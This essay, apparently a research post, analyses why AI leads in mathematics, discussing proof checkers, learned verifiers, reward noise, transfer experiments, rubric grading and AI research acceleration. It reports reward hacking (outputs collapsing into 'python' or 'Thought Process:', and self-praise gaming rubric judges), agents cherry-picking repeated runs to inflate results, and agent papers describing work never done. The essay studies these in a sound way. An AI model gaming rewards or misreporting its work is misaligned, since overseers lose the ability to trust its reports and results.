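Lean was clearly not necessary for a gold medal, and it wasn't faster either. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model finished within the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours per session. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), ByteDance's system worked for days at its most thorough setting, and people first had to translate the problems into Lean.

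Lean did help the systems that used it. Seed-Prover needed 8,192 independent attempts to prove one 2022 Olympiad problem, but the equivalent of only 64 to 256 when it could read Lean's error messages and revise its proofs. This is a single problem, but it shows that a checker can greatly reduce the work needed even after training.

The systems that used Lean also benefited from existing written mathematics. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that first writes an informal proof, breaks it into small intermediate results and then tries to prove each in Lean. Its developers say they chose this design partly because far more proofs exist in prose than in formal languages. Google gave its model a curated set of good solutions and some general hints, and thanks 50 experts by name for providing data and evaluations. OpenAI's team of three suggests considerably less mathematical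 effort.

The main unknown is how OpenAI and Google graded informal proofs during training. OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote that progress on such proofs "calls for going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards", according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Neither company has disclosed what replaced those rewards, but training must have used some signal of which proofs were better.

Informal proofs are harder to check than numerical answers, but easier to check than most other work. OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists to grade its model's proofs, with three grading each proof, and all three agreed every time. Three experienced managers would be much less likely to agree about a hiring plan. The gold medals are therefore good evidence that progress in mathematics doesn't need a formal checker, but weak evidence that it would have been as fast without any reliable way to tell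 good proofs from bad ones.

The Olympiad systems also help explain why AI has been weaker in combinatorics. Seed-Prover proved 72 of 85 past Olympiad problems in algebra, but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. AlphaProof had a similar weakness, and poor translation into Lean looked like a possible cause. But Wei told Sequoia Capital that hard combinatorics was also difficult for OpenAI's model, which didn't translate anything. He thinks these problems often require a leap of insight, while models do better when a solution consists of many small steps.

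### Teaching a model to mark proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a method for training on informal proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

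They then trained a second model, the verifier, to list the problems with a proof and predict the experts' mark. If the experts gave s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. The verifier could therefore earn full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the errors it listed. Shao and colleagues trained a third model to judge whether the listed errors were real, and included its judgement in the verifier's reward. The third model's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

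The verifier's marks could now serve as rewards for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to mark its own work. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%:

- A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1.
- A worthless proof that the model honestly marks as worthless, with an accurate account of what is wrong, earns 0.24.
- A worthless proof that the model claims is perfect earns 0.

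The model therefore gains nothing by bluffing, and the best way to earn more is to find its own mistakes and fix them.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier read each new proof many times and used the third model to check any errors the verifier reported. A proof with no confirmed errors received full marks. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human markers completely. The team reports that the automated marks agreed well with those of experts, but doesn't give a figure.

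If a single reading has a 10% chance of catching a certain gap, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about once in 850 times. But readings by the same model aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, that nine leading models used as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Two independent readings would both miss the gap 81% of the time.

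The finished system nevertheless did very well when human experts marked its proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The Putnam solutions had been public for most of a year, so the model may have seen some of them. That is less of a concern for the 2025 Olympiad, which took place a few months before DeepSeek published its results.

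DeepSeek's result weakens the argument that AI is good at mathematics because Lean can check proofs, but it supports the broader argument that AI is good at mathematics because proofs can be checked. The training still depended on a model that had learned from experts how to check proofs. This was possible because an error in a proof has a definite location. Finding the error may take hours, but once someone points to it, another reader can usually confirm it quickly.

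Some other work has this property too. A lawyer can point to two contradictory clauses in a contract, for example, whereas a marketing plan can fail without any sentence in it being wrong. If learned checks work as well for contracts as for proofs, mathematics is less special than the argument from Lean implies, and parts of law could catch up fairly soon.

Hilton doubted that such methods would take AI far past human level. In the comments on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he guessed that the Olympiad systems still depended on known answers or published solutions. DeepSeek's verifier didn't need published solutions, which counts against that guess. But the system still had difficulty with the hardest Olympiad problems, so its performance doesn't show that a learned check would be reliable enough for a proof no person could follow.

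### Ciphers, video games and a signature scheme

If easy checking explains the lead, AI should also advance quickly in checkable fields unrelated to mathematics contests, such as programming. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that, two months after the Olympiad, Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of the main university programming contest and solved a problem that no university team had solved. But AI companies have worked at least as hard on programming as on mathematics, so this result fits the effort explanation equally well.

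Historical ciphers are a better test, because AI companies have almost no commercial reason to train models to read old letters. Their solutions are also easy to check, since a wrong key produces gibberish. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Claude Shannon's work on information theory implies that each extra letter makes a random string about nine times less likely to read as English. A 50-letter message therefore reads as English under roughly one wrong key in 5 × 10⁴⁷. There are far fewer keys than that, so anyone who finds a readable solution can be almost certain that it is right.

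In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of these ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. That is a much higher success rate than the 3% to 9% on open mathematical problems. However, many of the ciphers had attracted few serious attempts, so they were probably easier.

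Rebuilding the source code of old video games is similar. A commercial game comes as machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. Hobbyists try to write readable source code that produces the same program. They can test each piece by turning it into machine code and comparing the result with the original. Rebuilding a game this way used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that by October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI, and that decomp.dev, a website for such projects, had announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

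Companies have little reason to train models for this either, especially as it may infringe copyright. But they train models heavily on ordinary programming, which requires many of the same skills, so the games are weaker evidence against the effort explanation than the ciphers. The comparison with the original also tests only whether the code does the right thing, not whether the variable names make sense or another programmer could follow it.

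The third case is HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Breaking a key with a strength of 128 bits, for example, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits cuts that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

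Cryptographers can check such an attack by running it on smaller keys and calculating how much more computation larger keys would require. That takes longer than running Lean, but it doesn't require waiting for a real attack. The work took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists further flaws in quantum-resistant cryptography that Anthropic has since announced.

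HAWK is weaker evidence than the ciphers that checking explains the lead, because Anthropic chose the target and paid for the work, and breaking a signature scheme is largely a mathematical problem. It does show that a fairly small effort, in this case one researcher and $100,000, can be enough where people can check the result. Companies have spent much more trying to automate driving.

### Checkable tasks where AI still struggles

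Easy checking alone doesn't make a task easy to automate. General-purpose models still struggle to control a simulated robot and to answer some easy questions about pictures, although a program can check both. They were also slow to learn online shopping.

Evolution explains the first two cases well. A lack of training is also a plausible explanation for the robot. Patel's explanation, that developers couldn't repeat the task often enough, fits online shopping better than either of these.

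AI also does poorly at some abstract tasks that are hard to check, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Explaining mathematics is a particularly useful example because it belongs to the same field as proving, and both have much the same written record. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped write a human version of OpenAI's proof about unit distances, told The Washington Post in August that the top models overexplain the easy parts of an argument and rush through the hard ones.

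| | A program can check the result | No program can reliably check it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract work | Formal proofs, ciphers and rebuilt games: AI is strong | Explaining proofs and judging philosophical arguments: AI is weaker |
| Seeing and moving | A robot in a simulation, questions about pictures: AI is weaker | Comforting a crying child, for example: little evidence |

Evolution doesn't easily explain the difference within the top row, because all the work there is recent, and checking alone doesn't easily explain the difference within the left-hand column. But effort could account for some of each difference. Wei calls the style of his model's Olympiad proofs "atrocious" and says the team hadn't tried hard to make them readable. So companies might get much better explanations if they worked on them, although they would first have to decide how to score an explanation.

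### Changing only the reward

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train the same model on the same problems but change how its answers are graded. If good checking matters, less accurate grading should produce a worse model.

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. On average, a right answer then receives a − b more reward than a wrong one. For a perfect checker, this difference is 1. If the checker gives the wrong verdict at random 40% of the time, the difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training still favours right answers, but theory predicts it will be only about a fifth as fast. At 50%, the difference is 0, so the model can't learn from the checker's verdicts.

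Experiments roughly confirm this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72% on a set of 500 contest problems, compared with 76% when all the marks were correct. A different model's performance collapsed when only 30% of the marks were wrong. But training can still work with many more errors than we might expect, as long as they are random.

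Errors that a model can learn to exploit do far more damage. The experiments in the table used different models and tests, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| How the training marked answers | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks on 40% of questions | 72.0% | 75.9% with correct marks |
| Wrong answers passed if they contained the word "python" | 0.6% | 85.6% with correct marks |
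| The model's most common answer counted as right | 2.4% | 44.0% before it collapsed |
| The most common answer counted only after a proof in Lean | 35.4% | 35.6% with the true answers |

In the second experiment, the model learned to write "python" instead of solving the problem. Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. One rewarded certain openings so readily that 94% of the outputs of the model it was training became the words "Thought Process:". Lean's great advantage may therefore be that its mistakes are hard to exploit as well as rare.

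The last two rows are among the best evidence for the checking explanation. A model that marked its own answers by majority vote became more consistent in its answers but worse at mathematics. In separate experiments, adding a check in Lean gave almost the same result as using the true answers. The check was imperfect because the answers first had to be translated automatically into Lean, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

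One well-known result seems to contradict all this. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised for mathematics, with random rewards, and its score on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Taken at face value, this means about three-quarters of the benefit of training on checkable rewards did not come from checking.

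But random rewards did little for other families of models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that they had little effect on a Llama model or made it worse. Qwen also seems to have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word for 55% of the problems, while the Llama model did so for only 4%. On new problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

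Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings, with some researchers blaming memorised problems and others blaming details of the training method. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can make an ability more usable if the model already has it. On this view, Qwen had already learned much of the mathematics from the written record, and almost any further training could bring it out. That is good evidence that the record matters for familiar problems, but it has little bearing on unsolved problems, whose answers are not in the record.

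These experiments covered a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models were large. Most of the tasks were mathematical, so the results are weak evidence about other work.

A study of medical answers is an exception. A language model judged each answer during training against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. With a weak judge, the share of newly awarded points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. This did not happen with a strong judge. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those from the untrained model 78% of the time. The stronger judge had helped the model satisfy the rubric, but the rubric was a poor description of a good medical answer. Mathematical proofs rarely have this problem, because the theorem's statement specifies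 what a proof must establish.

### How much each explanation accounts for

We can't assign each cause a percentage of the lead, because their effects multiply. Suppose learning from textbooks raises a model's success rate on some problems from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Training with a checker can then raise it to one in ten, when it might otherwise have stayed at one in a thousand. But that training depends on the textbooks, because a model that started at one in a billion would almost never produce a success to reward.

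Checking probably explains most of AI's lead in proving over abstract work that is hard to score, such as explaining ideas or exercising judgement. Proving and explaining mathematics differ more in how well they can be checked than in effort or the written record, and the reward experiments show directly that bad marks can ruin training. Checking also accounts better than the written record for how AI could get past human level.

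The written record probably explains much of how models became competent at familiar mathematics. It helps less to explain mathematics' lead over law, which has a huge written record of its own.

Effort directed at mathematics probably explains a good deal of the timing. AI models solved Olympiad problems in 2025 but most of Tomokiyo's ciphers only in autumn 2026, although the ciphers were just as easy to check and nobody seems to have needed a special model for them. But once general models were strong enough, they solved the ciphers within weeks and without any large new investment. Effort therefore probably does not account for most of the lead.

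Evolution explains little of mathematics' lead over office work. It may explain much of the lead over seeing and moving, but nobody can be sure until companies have trained general-purpose models on robots as intensively as on mathematics.

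## Whether ability in mathematics carries over to other work

If training on mathematics also makes an AI model better at programming, law and accounting, companies may not have to train models on every kind of work separately, and other work should be automated soon after mathematics. Hilton expects this transfer of ability to be limited. Several groups have measured it, though mostly in small models.

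### One model trained in two ways

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. All were good at mathematics, but for most, the gains did not carry over to other tasks.

These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model not yet trained to be an assistant, and trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions after the team had removed those with wrong answers. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which its own solutions were checked against the known answers. The table gives their scores in percent.

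| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
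| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score. But imitation made the model worse at programming and on all four tests in the bottom rows, which need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved every score, although the score for following instructions rose by less than a point.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

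index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests).

A relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the original score, so going from 40% to 50% is a relative gain of 25%. After reinforcement learning, the index was about 80 for the other reasoning tests and 29 for the tests that need little reasoning. After imitation, it was 69 and −41, respectively.

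The index makes transfer look larger than it was, because tests with very low starting scores dominate it. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%. Guessing on that test's yes/no and multiple-choice questions would earn far more than 10.7%, so the original model probably wasn't answering in the expected form. Without the planning test, the first index falls from about 80 to 15 for reinforcement learning and from 69 to about zero for imitation. Without the questions about a conversation, the index of 29 falls to about 5. Some of the losses after imitation may also be artificial, since a model that scores 2.3% on yes/no questions is giving few readable answers.

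Training on mathematics alone still yields gains of 11 points in programming and 15 in science, but very little on everyday tasks.

Reinforcement learning did less damage because it changed the model less. It can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time, whereas imitation makes the model copy another model's words. Huan and colleagues asked the trained models to write a resignation email, then counted the words that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. The 158 included several instances of "Wait", which is useful in a long calculation but out of place in the email.

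### Mathematics gains more from other training than it gives

Later experiments mostly agree. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a model's other skills better than imitation does, but that gains outside mathematics are limited. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two small models trained on mathematics maintained or slightly improved their scores in general logic and programming. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples, with a program checking each one. The model also improved on four other mathematics tests, again through reinforcement learning and not the imitation that preceded it.

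*When Domains Interact* (2026) tested transfer in both directions by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four made the model better at mathematics. It improved somewhat at science when trained on the other subjects, but it improved at logic and puzzles mainly when trained on logic and puzzles.

This asymmetry could help explain why mathematics is ahead, since almost any training in reasoning would improve it. But the mathematics test used the same 500 problems that an older Qwen model seems to have partly memorised. If the newer model had seen them too, its score on them would be unusually easy to raise.

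*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of training environments, suggests why ability might carry over to some subjects and not others. Mathematics, programming and science make up much of the text that models learn from, so models already have a lot of hidden ability in these subjects, and reinforcement learning in one helps bring out ability in the others. Abstract logic puzzles are much rarer in that text, and models' performance on them improves little from training in other subjects. If this is right, training on mathematics should help more with a textbook question about tax than with a particular company's accounts, which are not in any model's training text.

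None of these experiments tested accounting, contracts or any other office work that takes hours, and the models were tiny by the standards of 2026. Leading companies train their models on many subjects at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's skill at drafting a report comes from training on mathematics.

### Training on tasks without a right answer

Companies can also train models on other work directly, even where no program can check the result. They usually write a rubric and have a language model mark each answer against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rubric-based tests for law, finance, consulting, science and writing.

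Suppose the task is to advise a small shop on whether to register for sales tax. A rubric might give three points for applying the correct threshold, two for noticing that the shop's sales are growing, and one for a clear recommendation. The model writes, say, eight answers, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the rest. This procedure is the same as in mathematics except for the judge.

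*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random marking errors, like those in the experiments on mathematics, do limited harm. Bias, however, always favours the same things, such as length, flattery, or a claim that the answer meets every requirement. If one answer has a true quality of 6 and another has a quality of 5 but gains 2 points for self-praise, the second scores higher, 7 to 6, and over thousands of rounds the model learns to praise its own answers.

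*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured this problem and tried a simple remedy. It trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using a language model as the judge. This judge and a stronger one then graded the trained models' answers to questions from other tests. The models had learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

The remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step of training. If 40% of the criteria are dropped, a trick that helps on only one criterion gets no reward in 40% of the steps. An answer that is better on five criteria gets no reward only when all five are dropped, which happens about 1% of the time. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Scores from the stronger judge improved by up to 3% on a hard medical test and 7% on a test of research questions, and the gap between the two judges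 narrowed.

These gains are small. One reason may be that over many steps the trick still earns about the same share of the points as before, only less regularly. The stronger judge is also a language model and may share some of the weaker one's biases. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix the rubric before training begins by simulating a model that looks for loopholes and closing the ones it finds, but it can't close any that the simulation misses.

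Rubrics therefore let companies train models on law and consulting without waiting months for results, which should help these fields lag less behind mathematics. But a developer can train a proof-writing model against Lean for a very long time before the model learns to cheat. Training against a rubric can soon stop improving the work, and the developer may not notice because the scores keep rising.

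### AI research is speeding up

AI research is a good test of how far AI's abilities extend, because it mixes programming and measurable goals with judgement about what to try. It is also the kind of work that matters most to Patel's forecast, which relies on an analogy between this research and the parts of mathematics that AI does best.

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace on an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.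 METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years' worth of progress in the past year.

The estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge whether it was convincing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and its staff saw the redacted evidence. So a real acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain.

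OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The low figure for serving code is surprising if easy checking matters most, because engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. A plausible reason is that the code has to fit a huge system with many arrangements of its own that no model learned about in training. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% is weak evidence about the tasks they kept for themselves.

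### When agents do the whole project

AI has done much worse at complete research projects. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train language models. The team compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had read about, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, which is thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

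GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and correcting for the slowdown lowers the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from older methods that the model knew. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If the scores of identical runs typically differ from their average by about one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method has no effect.

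The models failed at this task even though a program could score it. Each test of an idea took a long training run, so they couldn't test and discard thousands of bad ideas, as they can when searching for a proof. But a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure, because the training data of two newer models probably included descriptions of the human method, and they still didn't match its results.

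In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose research questions that no program could score. They took the questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering unaided. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

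The agents started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and soon gave them up. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Their AI reviewers never recommended accepting a draft and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So they had at least some of the criticism they needed but couldn't make good use of it.

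Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a larger test with newer models had a similar outcome. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for 15 follow-up projects to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The projects needed only a computer. The scientists listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet, and the AI agents could read them in advance.

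Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. In 114 of them (84%), the automated judge found a breach of basic integrity, such as a description of work the agent had never done. Requiring a paper to meet every condition is strict. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while the other eight agents together passed on 10 of 120. Its papers may have been more honest, or it may have judged them leniently. In mathematics, Lean would have rejected a proof with an invented step before anyone had to read it.

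### Why all these findings can be true

A company's research can speed up a great deal even if AI can't complete a single project. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks that each take a researcher three hours. The researcher gives each task to an agent first, spends half an hour checking the result, and redoes the task if the agent failed. With a success rate of 46%, the average task takes the researcher

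0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours,

so the project goes about 1.4 times as fast. With a success rate of 79%, it would go 2.7 times as fast, and with 25%, only 1.1 times. But if the agent had to do all 20 tasks alone, and one failure ruined the project, a 46% success rate would give it about one chance in five million. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, so their real chances are better than that, but the contrast remains large.

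The researcher in this example also chose the 20 tasks. METR measured what people and AI achieve together, and OpenAI measured tasks that people had selected. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves which experiments were worth running and when to start again, and they failed at those decisions.

Some of the difference may also come from the models. METR's data include unreleased Anthropic models, while Kirgis and colleagues used a public model that newer ones had overtaken by autumn. Their study therefore doesn't establish a limit on what AI could do by the end of the year.

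Two members of that team, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that better AI should speed up AI research dramatically if the remaining bottlenecks are easy to remove, but that the overall speed-up will be limited if many of them are hard to remove. By the formula that explained dynomight's modest gain in productivity, making half the work a hundred times faster makes the whole only about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect faster progress on checkable tasks alone to produce explosive progress in AI. Whether it would depends on how much of the improvement in AI comes from such tasks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

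### Waiting for the laboratory

Laboratory work is often the slow step in the experimental sciences. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the need for data from real-world experiments could be a bottleneck even for AI research, and biology and chemistry depend on such data far more.

If a laboratory's researchers think of five hypotheses a week and can test five, they have no backlog. If AI helps them think of eight, they still test only five, and the backlog grows by three a week, or about 150 a year. They may make more discoveries if AI also helps them choose the best five, but a 60% increase in hypotheses won't by itself increase discoveries by the same amount.

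Mathematicians have a similar problem with proofs that nobody has time to read. But a computer can at least verify that those proofs are correct, whereas an untested hypothesis about a protein may be false.

### How long the lag might be

AI's progress in programming and on scientific questions with definite answers is now only slightly behind its progress in mathematics. These subjects gained the most from training on mathematics in the transfer experiments, and their answers can also be checked quickly.

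OpenAI's figures suggest that models' progress on the separate tasks that make up technical research lags their progress on tasks with checkable answers by one or two years. On METR's curve with k = 1, a success rate of 46% on three-hour research tasks implies a time horizon of about 2.6 hours in October, up from 54 minutes in March, which is a doubling every 4.6 months. For tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. At OpenAI's rate of improvement, the horizon for research tasks would reach 27 hours in about 16 months. This estimate is rough, because it uses only two data points and because researchers probably hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

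Office work that experts can mark with a rubric, such as legal drafting and financial analysis, probably has a similar or somewhat longer lag. Transfer from mathematics won't help it much, and rubrics are less reliable than a proof checker. In November, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

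The lag is likely to be longer for work in which people must decide what the task is, such as choosing a research direction or running a department. Researchers have only just begun to measure AI's ability to do this, so nobody knows how fast it is improving. The acceleration that METR found could widen mathematics' lead for a while, because METR measured it on well-specified tasks and progress in judgement may not speed up as much. The gap would narrow again if the faster research produced models that learned judgement from far fewer examples, as Patel expects.

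Better models can reduce the lag least in work that has to wait for physical processes. Even if an AI system designed better drugs than any chemist, patients would still have to take them for months or years before anyone knew whether they were safe. With more laboratories and larger trials, scientists could test more drugs at once, but each trial would take about as long as before.

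## What forecasters expected of mathematics and of other work

Most forecasters expected research mathematics to be among the last things AI would master. The optimists of the 1950s expected it sooner, but they were decades too early. Logicians knew long before 2026 that a computer can check a proof, so if that makes mathematics easier to automate than other work, forecasters could have predicted it.

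### Ten years from 1958

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had some reason for optimism. In 1956 their program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, they and their colleague Cliff Shaw listed the program as a co-author of an article on the results, but a logic journal would not publish it.

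In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, become world chess champion, and compose music that critics valued. An essay in Boston Review recounts that the deadlines passed unmet, and that Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, 29 years late.

How late the prediction about a theorem came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the argument themselves and the computer only worked through the cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The prediction came true 28 years late if that result was important enough, about the same delay as for chess, and 58 years late if only something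 like the Navier–Stokes problem counts.

Newell and Simon expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people think about. They weren't claiming that mathematics was especially easy to automate.

### Two ratings of the same job

Later forecasters thought mathematicians were fairly safe. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 US occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. It put mathematicians at 4.7%, compared with 38% for translators, 48% for programmers, 79% for truck drivers and 94% for accountants.

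To get these figures, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then took nine ratings of each occupation from a US government database, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires. They fitted a statistical model to the labels and ratings of the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation would be a 1. Mathematicians were not among the 70, so the model estimated their 4.7% from their ratings alone.

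None of the nine ratings measured how easily anyone could check the work. Frey and Osborne came close to the argument from checking, though, when they wrote that the main obstacle to computerising creativity was stating our creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. Logicians had already done this for proofs, but nobody had done it for deciding which theorems are worth proving, and Frey and Osborne included the development of new principles among a mathematician's tasks. Their estimate was for the whole job, so AI's success at proving theorems doesn't refute it.

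Ten years later, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). For each task in an occupation, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. Human raters thought it could for all of mathematicians' tasks, counting those that would need extra software built around the model. GPT-4 rated the same tasks and gave mathematicians 100% even without the extra software.

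Both estimates could be right. If AI halves the time each task takes, a mathematician works twice as fast but still has to do every task. Eloundou and colleagues didn't single out mathematics, since tax preparers also scored 100% on the human raters' broad measure. They foresaw that language models would matter to mathematicians, but not that AI would do better at mathematics than at tax preparation.

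### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Their combined answers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053. The date for matching the best students in the Putnam contest was about 2050. Research mathematics, which meant routinely thinking of and proving theorems good enough for top journals, had the latest date of all 32 milestones, about 2059. Only 31 people answered the question about research mathematics.

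Mathematics was still expected to take longest in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey had a new question about solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. The researchers gave this an even chance within 27 years, by about 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. Proving publishable theorems came next at 22 years, followed by writing a good machine-learning paper at 19 and installing the wiring in a new house at 17.

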